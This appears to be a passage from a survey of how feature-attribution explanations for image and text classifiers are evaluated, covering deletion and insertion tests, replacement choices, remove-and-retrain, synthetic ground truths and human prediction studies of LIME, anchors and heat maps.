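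Deletion and insertion can also rank explanations of the same prediction differently. Suppose a classifier returns "dog" if the head and body of the same dog are visible, and a photograph shows two dogs. One explanation selects the head and body of the left dog, and another selects the two heads. The classifier returns "dog" when only the left dog is visible, but also when only the left dog is hidden. It doesn't return "dog" when only the two heads are visible, or when only they are hidden. The left dog is therefore the better explanation under insertion, which tests whether the selected parts are sufficient, and the two heads are better under deletion, which tests whether the prediction depends on them.

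Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between three common criteria, including these two. They argue that requiring faithfulness does not settle which comparisons to make or what counts as a good result, so whoever runs the test has to justify those choices by what the explanation is for. That seems right for the two dogs, where both explanations are true of the classifier.

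### The replacement can decide the winner

A more serious problem is that the tests perturb images just as many explanation methods do. Occlusion with black squares measures nearly the same thing as a deletion test that fills the deleted areas with black. If the network responds to the black squares themselves, the attributions and the test share the same error, and the method scores well because of it. Pham and colleagues found the same circularity in text.

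In a manuscript dated June 2024 and posted in December 2025, Picard and colleagues measured how much it matters what replaces the deleted pixels. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 replacements, including noise, single colours, shuffled pixels and versions that preserve some of the image's frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement, so someone who wanted to promote a particular method could look for a replacement that favours it.

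The effect doesn't depend on the complexity of deep networks. Take the linear model $f=-x_1-3x_2$ at the point $(-4,-1)$, where its score is 4 + 3 = 7. One test sets a feature to zero, and another adds random noise between 0 and 1, which averages 0.5.

| Features changed | Score after setting to zero | Average score after adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| $x_1$ only | 3 | 6.5 |
| $x_2$ only | 4 | 5.5 |
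| Both | 0 | 5 |

Setting $x_1$ to zero reduces the model's output more than setting $x_2$ to zero, so a map that ranks $x_1$ first gets the better (lower) deletion score, 1.5 compared with 2. Adding noise to $x_2$ reduces the output more than adding noise to $x_1$, so a map that ranks $x_2$ first gets the better score in that test, 5.25 compared with 5.75. Gradient × input assigns 4 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$, so it is the better method in the first test. The size of the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, so ranking features by gradient size is better in the second.

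Neither ranking misrepresents the model. At this point, $x_1$ contributes more to the score, but $x_2$ has a larger effect per unit of change. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best order when features are replaced with zero. When noise is added instead, the best order depends only on the model's weights, not on the feature values.

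Some tests check the size of the attributions as well as their order. Shanklin and colleagues describe one called infidelity, from 2019. It subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input and compares the resulting drop in the score with the drop that the attributions $\phi$ predict:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

For the linear model, the plain gradient $(-1,-3)$ predicts every drop exactly, so its infidelity is zero for any perturbation. The gradient has lower infidelity than gradient × input even when the perturbation sets features to zero, which is the opposite of the deletion result. This is because the formula treats an attribution as a change per unit of input, and gradient × input isn't meant to be one.

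### A stable score from strange images

Picard and colleagues tested 14,000 explanations on ResNet50 and found that insertion rankings were steadier than deletion rankings. However, they also found that 80% of the insertion score arose on out-of-distribution images, which weakens the case for preferring insertion. Most of the deletion score arose on images whose activations in the network were close to those of ordinary images. The 80% figure is less exact than it sounds, because it is also the cut-off they used to plot where each score accumulates.

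The difference follows from where the curves start. Deletion starts with the intact photograph, and with a good map the class score is already low by the time much of the image is gone. Insertion starts with only the replacement, and with a good map the class score rises while most of the image is still missing. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mainly rewards maps that need only a few steps to get past these mostly replaced images, which are unfamiliar to the network. This would explain why the choice of replacement matters less for insertion, but it also means that the stable ranking partly reflects how the network handles unfamiliar images. On a vision transformer, tested with 9 replacements and 6,000 explanations, deletion was as unstable as on ResNet50, and insertion was slightly unstable too.

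They propose running the tests with the replacement described earlier, an image that produces zero activations just before the network's last layer. This replacement balances removal and familiarity better than the standard ones, but that doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of methods is right.

Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search for the image may also stop at a poor solution. Because the image differs from one network to the next, each network gets a different test, which makes scores harder to compare between networks.

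*Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its deletion and insertion scores over three replacements: black, the mean colour and blur. An average is harder to manipulate than a score from a single replacement, but it doesn't help if all the replacements produce images unfamiliar to the network. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) instead checks whether an altered image produces hidden activations similar to those of the original. The class score can't show this, since a network may reach the same output through different activations.

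### Removing the least important parts first

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, proposed a fix that keeps the ordinary replacements. They built 40 versions of the removal test by combining four numbers of superpixels (25 to 5,000), five replacements and two differently trained ResNet50 networks. They used each version to rank five gradient and propagation methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs. Removing the most important parts first gave 17 different rankings across the 40 versions, and removing the least important parts first gave 23.

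The rankings contradicted each other even when only three methods were compared. When pieces of other training photographs filled the gaps, removing the most important parts first ranked integrated gradients first, LRP second and the plain gradient last. Removing the least important parts first ranked LRP first, the plain gradient second and integrated gradients last. When a diffusion model generated the filling instead, each order of removal gave the ranking that the other had given with the photographs.

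Blücher and colleagues explain this by how random removal affects the network. Let $R$ be the average class probability when superpixels are removed in random order. $R$ is low if the replacement disrupts the network's predictions. If $R$ is 0.2, removing the most important parts first can lower the average by at most 0.2, so good and bad maps have similar scores. Removing the least important parts first can raise it by up to 0.8, so the scores can differ much more between maps. If $R$ is 0.8, the situation is reversed. In versions with a low $R$, random order even beat established methods.

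They therefore add the two improvements over random order, which always have a combined maximum of 1. The random averages cancel, leaving the symmetric relevance gain:

$$\text{SRG}=\text{average with least important removed first}-\text{average with most important removed first}$$

Pihlgren and Främling scored explanations by the same difference. Removing the least important parts first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, so SRG is essentially insertion minus deletion, with the same replacement used for both. SRG reduced the number of rankings from 17 or 23 to 7, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score over the 40 versions fell from at least 0.011 to 0.0005.

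These are the scores of several methods on one of the two networks, with 25 superpixels. The test filled the gaps with a simple inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding colours.

| Method | SRG |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same inpainting as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, mean colour | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| Removing one superpixel, same inpainting | 0.33 |
| Adding one superpixel to an otherwise replaced image, same inpainting | 0.25 |
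| Size of the gradient | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient × input | 0.05 |

The difference between the first two rows comes from the circularity. Blücher and colleagues measured it for four replacements. This table shows how much lower the SRG was than for Shapley values that used the same replacement as the test:

| Replacement in the Shapley values | Test: mean colour | Test: other photographs | Test: colour from the image | Test: inpainting |
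|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| Other photographs | 0.001 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.048 |
| Colour from the image | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.062 |
| Inpainting | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0 |

The Shapley version that matched the test scored best in three columns and practically tied for best in the fourth. Matching helps, but it doesn't explain the Shapley values' whole lead over LRP, since even the version with the worst match scored 0.40, while LRP scored 0.35. Some of that lead may still come from how the test works, because Shapley values measure the effect of removing whole superpixels, exactly as the test does, while LRP scores single pixels, which the researchers then averaged within each superpixel.

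Picard and colleagues repeated the SRG test with 12 methods and 10 replacements on a version of ResNet50 and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They think Blücher and colleagues got steadier results because they hadn't tried replacements that remove a lot of information. That may be part of the reason, although using pieces of other photographs as replacements did make the class probability fall steeply in the earlier study. The number of methods probably matters too, because 12 methods have many more chances than five to swap ranks when their scores are close. SRG improves on either score alone, but its results can still depend on the choice of replacement.

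### Training a new network on what remains

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, took a different approach to unfamiliar images. Their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image.
2. The program replaces a chosen share of the highest-ranked pixels in all of these images.
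3. A new network trains on the altered images from the beginning.
4. The researchers measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Because the new network was trained on images with gaps, a fall in its accuracy should reflect lost information, whereas in an ordinary deletion test it could equally reflect the network's unfamiliarity with gaps. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. The exceptions were VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image.

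The objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose a classifier identifies a bird by its left wing and ignores the right wing, which has the same pattern. A faithful map marks only the left wing. If ROAR removes the left wing from every image, the new network can learn to use the right wing and may be just as accurate, so the faithful map would get a bad score. A map that marked both wings would score better, although it describes the original network less well.

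A retrained network can also exploit the shape of the gaps. If a map closely outlines each bird, the replaced pixels form a bird-shaped hole, and the new network may learn to recognise species by the hole. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label a set of pixels holds for a network that can adapt to their absence. This is a reasonable way to study the data, but it doesn't test what one trained network computes. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework, which covers tests of a fixed model.

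ROAR also requires a lot of computation, because it trains a new network for every explanation method and every share of removed pixels. Training a single network on incomplete images, as Hase and colleagues did with texts, would require less, but it would still not be the network already in use.

### Planting the evidence

If researchers construct the images themselves, they can know in advance which pixels matter. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, warn that "the right answer" can mean either the pixels that determine the correct label or the pixels that influence the network. A faithful explanation must match the second, even if the network has learned something undesirable.

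The simplest tests try to make the two coincide. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) pastes filled or empty circles, squares and triangles onto crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The background carries no information about the shape, so a map that marks it is probably wrong. In an ordinary photograph of a bird, the network may also use the background, so a faithful map may extend beyond the bird's outline. The test is less fair to maps that mark only part of a shape. A network could tell triangles from circles by a single corner, and a map that marked only this corner would be faithful but look incomplete.

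*ShapBPT* (2026) removes this uncertainty by replacing the network with a formula. If $G$ is the set of pixels that belong to the object, the score of an image in which the pixels $S$ are visible is

$$f(S)=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|}$$

When half of the object is visible, the score is 0.5. Every object pixel should get an attribution of $1/|G|$, and every other pixel 0. On 574 ImageNet photographs, Shapley-based explanations that fitted their regions to the image's content did better than comparable ones that didn't, using the same number of runs. Like the simple models on which Garreau and Mardaoui tested LIME, the formula has a known correct answer. But it has no interactions between pixels, so it can't show how a method handles the redundancy and cooperation found in real networks.

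FunnyBirds, an earlier collection of artificial bird images, takes the answers from the trained network. Its creators can render the same bird with or without its beak or wings, so removing a part leaves no grey patch. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend this design to black-and-white images, tables and time series. For each part $S_j$, they define the correct importance as

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

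They tested nine widely used methods and report significant limitations. Their design solves the replacement problem about as well as possible, but they define importance as the occlusion score, which gives redundant parts no credit. The test will therefore mark a method wrong for correctly dividing the credit between two such parts. It is sound for methods meant to measure the effect of removing one part, but not for Shapley values.

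In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) planted more realistic evidence. An often-cited success of LRP was a map of a horse photograph that highlighted a photographer's watermark, which appeared unevenly across the classes in the training data. To test such discoveries, Clark and colleagues made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, a faint watermark covered part of 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. In the second, half of the images of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about the label. The third had no watermarks.

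They trained convolutional networks on each set and measured how well these separated cats from dogs. In this table, 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing:

| Watermarks in training | Tested with mostly dogs watermarked | Tested with half of each watermarked | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

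The networks in the first row clearly used the watermark, because their performance fell by 13 points when it stopped being informative. A faithful method should give the watermark far more importance in these networks than in the others, but none of the five methods did. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the watermarked area's relative importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

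Some attribution to the watermark may be correct even for the other networks. Those trained without watermarks did slightly worse when watermarks appeared, and a network trained on uninformative ones may need to detect them to discount them. But this can hardly explain why the networks that relied on the watermark stand out so little. The experiment is strong evidence that a highlighted watermark doesn't by itself reveal a shortcut. It tested integrated gradients, two versions of LRP and two other methods that use the network's internals. It didn't test LIME, RISE or occlusion, which may not share the weakness because they measure changes in the output.

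### Three explanations of a mammogram

A simpler check is to apply several methods to the same network and see whether they agree. Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, did this with LIME, RISE and SHAP. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant, and it was right on 96.4% of 56 test images. For each image, they counted the pixels in LIME's six most important segments and took the same number of top pixels from RISE and SHAP. The table shows the average share of pixels the sets had in common.

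| Methods | Shared pixels | Lowest image | Highest image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and RISE | 28.3% | 7.7% | 52.2% |
| LIME and SHAP | 24.7% | 8.7% | 48.2% |
| RISE and SHAP | 22.5% | 0% | 45.0% |
| All three | 9.5% | 0% | 25.9% |

The agreement is low, but it's hard to say how low because Rafferty and colleagues don't report the overlap expected by chance. Two random selections that each cover a fifth of the image would share 20% of their pixels on average.

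Different methods can disagree even if each is correct, because they measure different things. In this study, LIME used many small segments, SHAP used the default segmentation, and RISE used soft masks. The methods also combine the class scores differently. Still, when agreement is low, a doctor who sees only one of the maps can't take its highlighted area as the definitive reason for the diagnosis. High agreement wouldn't prove faithfulness, because the methods may share a weakness, such as sensitivity to how the network responds to a grey patch. People can also deliberately build classifiers for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

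Rafferty and colleagues also asked two radiologists to compare the explanations of ten images with the regions they considered relevant. The scale ran from 0 (completely different) to 3 (complete agreement), and no explanation received a 3. These are the averages of their scores:

| Method | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| RISE | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| SHAP | 0.6 | 0.7 |

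The first radiologist scored RISE highest and the second preferred SHAP, so the study's conclusion that RISE did best holds only for the first. With ten images and two people who often disagreed, the scores can't rank the methods, but they do support the narrower finding that both radiologists considered all three kinds of explanation poor. They criticised the maps for marking fragments of tumours along with many irrelevant areas, and for ignoring features such as the shape and margins of a mass.

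High accuracy doesn't show what a network uses to classify images, though Rafferty and colleagues rely on it when they assume that the methods are at fault and not the network. Suppose a classifier recognises malignant images by a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner. A map that highlights the mark is faithful, but a radiologist would give it a 0. The radiologist would prefer a map that highlights the tumour, even though it would hide the classifier's fault. Expert opinion can test whether an explanation is medically sensible, but it can test faithfulness only if the network is known to rely on the same evidence as the expert.

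This alternative could explain why all three methods tended to mark the black background as important on the same images, usually those in which the breast had an irregular shape. Rafferty and colleagues treat this as a shared failure caused by the small dataset and the quality of the images, but the network may instead have used the outline of the breast. Changing the outline while leaving the tumour intact, and checking whether the label changes, would help to decide between these explanations.

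## Do these explanations help people predict or correct a network?

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the reader. To measure usefulness, researchers show people some of a network's outputs with explanations, then ask them to predict its output on new inputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) use two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of that input.

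An explanation can be convincing without helping people predict a network's output. Suppose a network often confuses two species of fox, and its heat map marks the head in every photograph. The map seems sensible because a person would also look at the head. But it looks much the same whichever species the network predicts, so it doesn't help anyone guess the label.

A badly designed test can also make a useless explanation look good. LIME's output includes a predicted probability, so showing that output next to the new input reveals the network's prediction. And if a network is right 90% of the time, someone who ignores the explanations and names the correct class will predict 90% of its outputs. In their forward test, Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of inputs and tested people on another, half of which the network had misclassified.

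### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known human study of LIME measured people's trust and insight rather than how well they could predict a model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a simple classifier, using features from Google's Inception network, on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labeled 60 other photographs "wolf" if they had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

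Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the other two were a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same predictions with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions.

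| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, and three independent evaluators decided who had mentioned the snow. But no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have noticed the snow only because they looked again. The study also didn't include a sound classifier, so it can't show whether explanations would lower trust in one too.

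### Two pictures and 26 students

To test anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course to predict models' outputs. The students worked with the income and rearrest data from the simulated-user experiment, and with a network that answers questions about a picture. For each of two pictures, they predicted the network's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing an explanation. Each student used LIME for one picture and anchors for the other.

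The instructions were to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision here is the share of a person's actual predictions that were right. These are the results for the two pictures:

| Explanation | Precision | Questions answered | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5%, 68.4% | 39.8%, 30.8% | 18.7, 13.9 |
| One from LIME | 57.5%, 76.3% | 71.5%, 54.2% | 8.6, 11.1 |
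| One anchor | 93.0%, 98.9% | 31.9%, 27.3% | 5.4, 3.7 |

People given an anchor answered faster and were nearly always right when they answered, but they answered less than a third of the questions. Multiplying precision by the share of questions answered gives rough rates over all questions. With LIME, people predicted about 41% of the answers correctly for each of the two pictures and got 30% and 13% wrong. With anchors, they predicted 30% and 27% correctly and got at most about 2% wrong. LIME thus led to more correct predictions in total, but anchors are better when avoiding wrong predictions matters more.

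Anchors had a less consistent advantage over LIME on tabular data. After one explanation, precision on the rearrest data was 98% with either method, and on the income data it was 100% with anchors and 68% with LIME. After a second explanation, LIME was slightly ahead on the income data (90% against 87%) but well behind on the rearrest data (73% against 96%).

Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors, and many commented that anchors were easier to apply than a set of weights. Still, only about 13 people used each method on each picture. The study also didn't test a plain image classifier. The explanations of the question-answering network marked words in the question, not regions of the picture.

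### A stricter test on film reviews

Hase and Bansal required participants to make a prediction for every input, so a rule that rarely applies couldn't score better because people answered "I don't know" when it didn't apply. They tested 32 undergraduates, some of them twice, and collected 2,166 responses. One model was a bidirectional LSTM that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people's incomes.

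In the forward test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output on new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and repeated the predictions. The researchers tested three methods besides LIME and anchors. A decision boundary explanation changes the input step by step until the label changes. A prototype model classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples and shows the closest one. A composite explanation combines the other four.

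The table shows the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. It combines the forward and counterfactual tests. Before explanations, average accuracy was 63% on text and 71% on incomes.

| Method | Film reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 |
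| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME's gain on incomes is statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same responses by type of test instead, the only significant gain was the prototype model's 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. Two of the 20 comparisons are therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The intervals are wide, so the study doesn't show that the other explanations are useless. For the LSTM, anchors could have lowered accuracy by as much as 8 points or raised it by as much as 11. Participants also made the predictions without explanations first, so practice may account for part of any gain.

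An anchor can be correct but unhelpful. In one example, the LSTM rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". People had to predict whether the label would change for an altered sentence that began "A teary film" and also replaced "rich" and "human". The anchor guarantees the label only while "bittersweet" is present, so it gave no information about the new sentence. LIME gave its five chosen words weights below 0.04, which suggested that no single change mattered much. The label became negative, and only 7 of 13 responses, across all methods, were right.

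The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after seeing explanations they rated highly. Researchers still use such ratings to measure success. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, asked 65 graduate students to rate whether heat maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification, but not to predict anything.

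A larger study suggests that whether rules or weights help more depends on the data. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) had 340 people predict the output of small networks that classified wines and mushrooms from six attributes. Each explanation was a linear formula or a decision tree for the whole network. The formula's weights helped most with the wines, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and the tree's rules helped most with the mushrooms, where they didn't. People predicted less accurately when they had to remember the tree than when they could see it. These tasks are much simpler than classifying a photograph or a review, but the results offer one reason why the earlier studies of LIME and anchors disagree.

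### Showing where, but not what

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues ran the prediction test on image classifiers. They collected data from 1,150 people online, and about 240 per task passed the screening. Each participant saw one type of explanation, or none. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the network's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new photographs shown without explanations.

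The first task repeated the wolves and huskies with a similarly biased network. In the second, a network distinguished two plant families by leaves whose overall shape didn't reveal the family. In the third, a ResNet50 network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the two animal tasks, half of the labels people saw were wrong, so knowing the species didn't help.

One control group saw maps of the areas that catch the eye in a picture, which don't depend on the network. This checks whether people do better just because a map makes them pay more attention. The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds, calculated from the published results. Grad-CAM builds a coarse heat map from a late convolutional layer, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

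| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Eye-catching areas | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |

Occlusion, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad clearly helped people predict labels for the wolves. This evidence is better than the original study's because people had to predict labels, and separate groups saw the photographs with and without explanations. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave significant gains on the leaves, but occlusion's gain was not significant. No method helped significantly with the foxes.

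Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show which parts of an image the network relies on, but not which features of those parts matter. If a map marks the snow, the rule "snow means wolf" is easy to guess. A map that marks a fox's ears doesn't show whether their shape, width or colour matters, and both species have ears. The researchers measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more similar. This fits their explanation, but they compared only three tasks, which also differed in subject and difficulty.

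### Checking the label

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave 320 non-experts a more practical task. They showed them a photograph with a ResNet-34 network's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw an explanation, such as an extremal perturbation mask, which marks the small area that best preserves the class score. The researchers dropped SHAP after a pilot study because its maps were too noisy to be useful.

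Half of the participants judged general ImageNet photographs and half judged breeds of dog. A third of the images carried slight alterations designed to fool the network. This table shows how often people judged the label correctly:

| Shown in addition to the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
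| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heat map didn't differ significantly. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with the extremal perturbation mask than with the confidence score alone. Nguyen and colleagues observed that a heat map often marks only the main object or a broad part of the dog's body, whether the label is right or wrong.

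The map of the most prominent object came from a separate program that did not use the classifier. The network working alone made its accept-or-reject decisions with a confidence threshold. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, weighted to match the usual mix of easy and hard cases, people beat the network by 6 to 8 points with any of the three kinds of map, and by 4 points with only the confidence score. Since the prominent-object map helped too, despite containing no information about the network, the maps probably helped people examine the object more than they helped them understand the network.

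The similar training photographs worked better on ImageNet because people could compare them with the image being classified. For example, the network had labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and photographs of real lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Among 11 machine learning researchers, the six who saw similar photographs were right in 77% of cases and the five who saw Grad-CAM in 68%, but the groups were too small to establish a difference.

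### How correct an explanation must be

In the experiments by Colin and colleagues, methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and possibly less useful. But the methods also differed in how detailed their maps looked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied correctness directly. They simulated a classifier that sorted line graphs into two classes by a pattern in one stretch of the line, so they knew which stretch a correct heat map should mark. Four groups of about 50 people saw maps that overlapped with this stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

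Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more, with the heat map in view. People who saw maps with 70% or 55% overlap predicted worse than those who saw fully correct maps, but the 70% and 55% groups did about equally well. The comparison between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive. Less correct maps mainly reduced the number of people who found the pattern, rather than making everyone's predictions slightly worse.

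Even with perfect maps, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. Small differences in faithfulness between methods may therefore not matter to users. The experiment used artificial graphs so that people could not rely on prior knowledge, and the exact levels of accuracy may not apply to photographs.

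Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models instead of people. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model receives examples of a classifier's predictions with explanations, then predicts the classifier's output on new inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can make such predictions without using the explanations. If it can predict a sentiment label from the review alone, its success doesn't show that the explanation would help a person.

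### Correcting the network

In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94.0% of the test posts but only 57.3% of web pages about the same subjects, because it relied on features such as author names and message headers. A version trained on cleaned data did worse on the posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). People who compared explanations of the two classifiers were good at choosing the one that worked better on the web pages, even though the other was more accurate on the test posts.

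In the repair experiment, online workers without machine learning expertise saw ten posts, with ten important words marked in each, and chose words to delete. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words. Ten people each produced a new classifier in the first round. Five others worked on each of these in the second round, and the third round ended with 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers had never seen them. When the program chose posts that together covered many important words, three rounds took about 11 minutes of work and removed around 200 words. Accuracy improved less when posts were chosen at random.

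This is direct evidence that explanations can help people correct a text classifier, but the classifier wasn't a neural network. It treated each word as a separate feature, so deleting a word completely removed the clue that word provided. An LSTM could find the same clue in other words or in their order. The experiment also had no group that chose words from a plain list, so it doesn't show how much LIME's selection contributed.

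Image classifiers are harder to correct this way, because snow isn't a single feature that one can delete. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses models that classify an image through intermediate concepts. In a small study, people marked the concepts they considered misleading so that the researchers could remove them and retrain the model. The method requires a model built around concepts from the start.

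*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) has a teacher compare an original image with an altered version and decide whether to use the altered one for further training. The teacher is another network in most of the experiments and a person in some. A "random teacher", which accepts or rejects images by chance, serves as a control to test whether any improvement comes from the teacher's judgment or just from the additional training images. The LIME repair experiment had no such control.

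Neither approach tests whether a heat map from LIME, RISE or occlusion is enough to repair an ordinary convolutional classifier. If such a map shows that a network relies on snow, someone still has to find or create photographs of wolves without snow and huskies in snow, retrain the network, and test it again.
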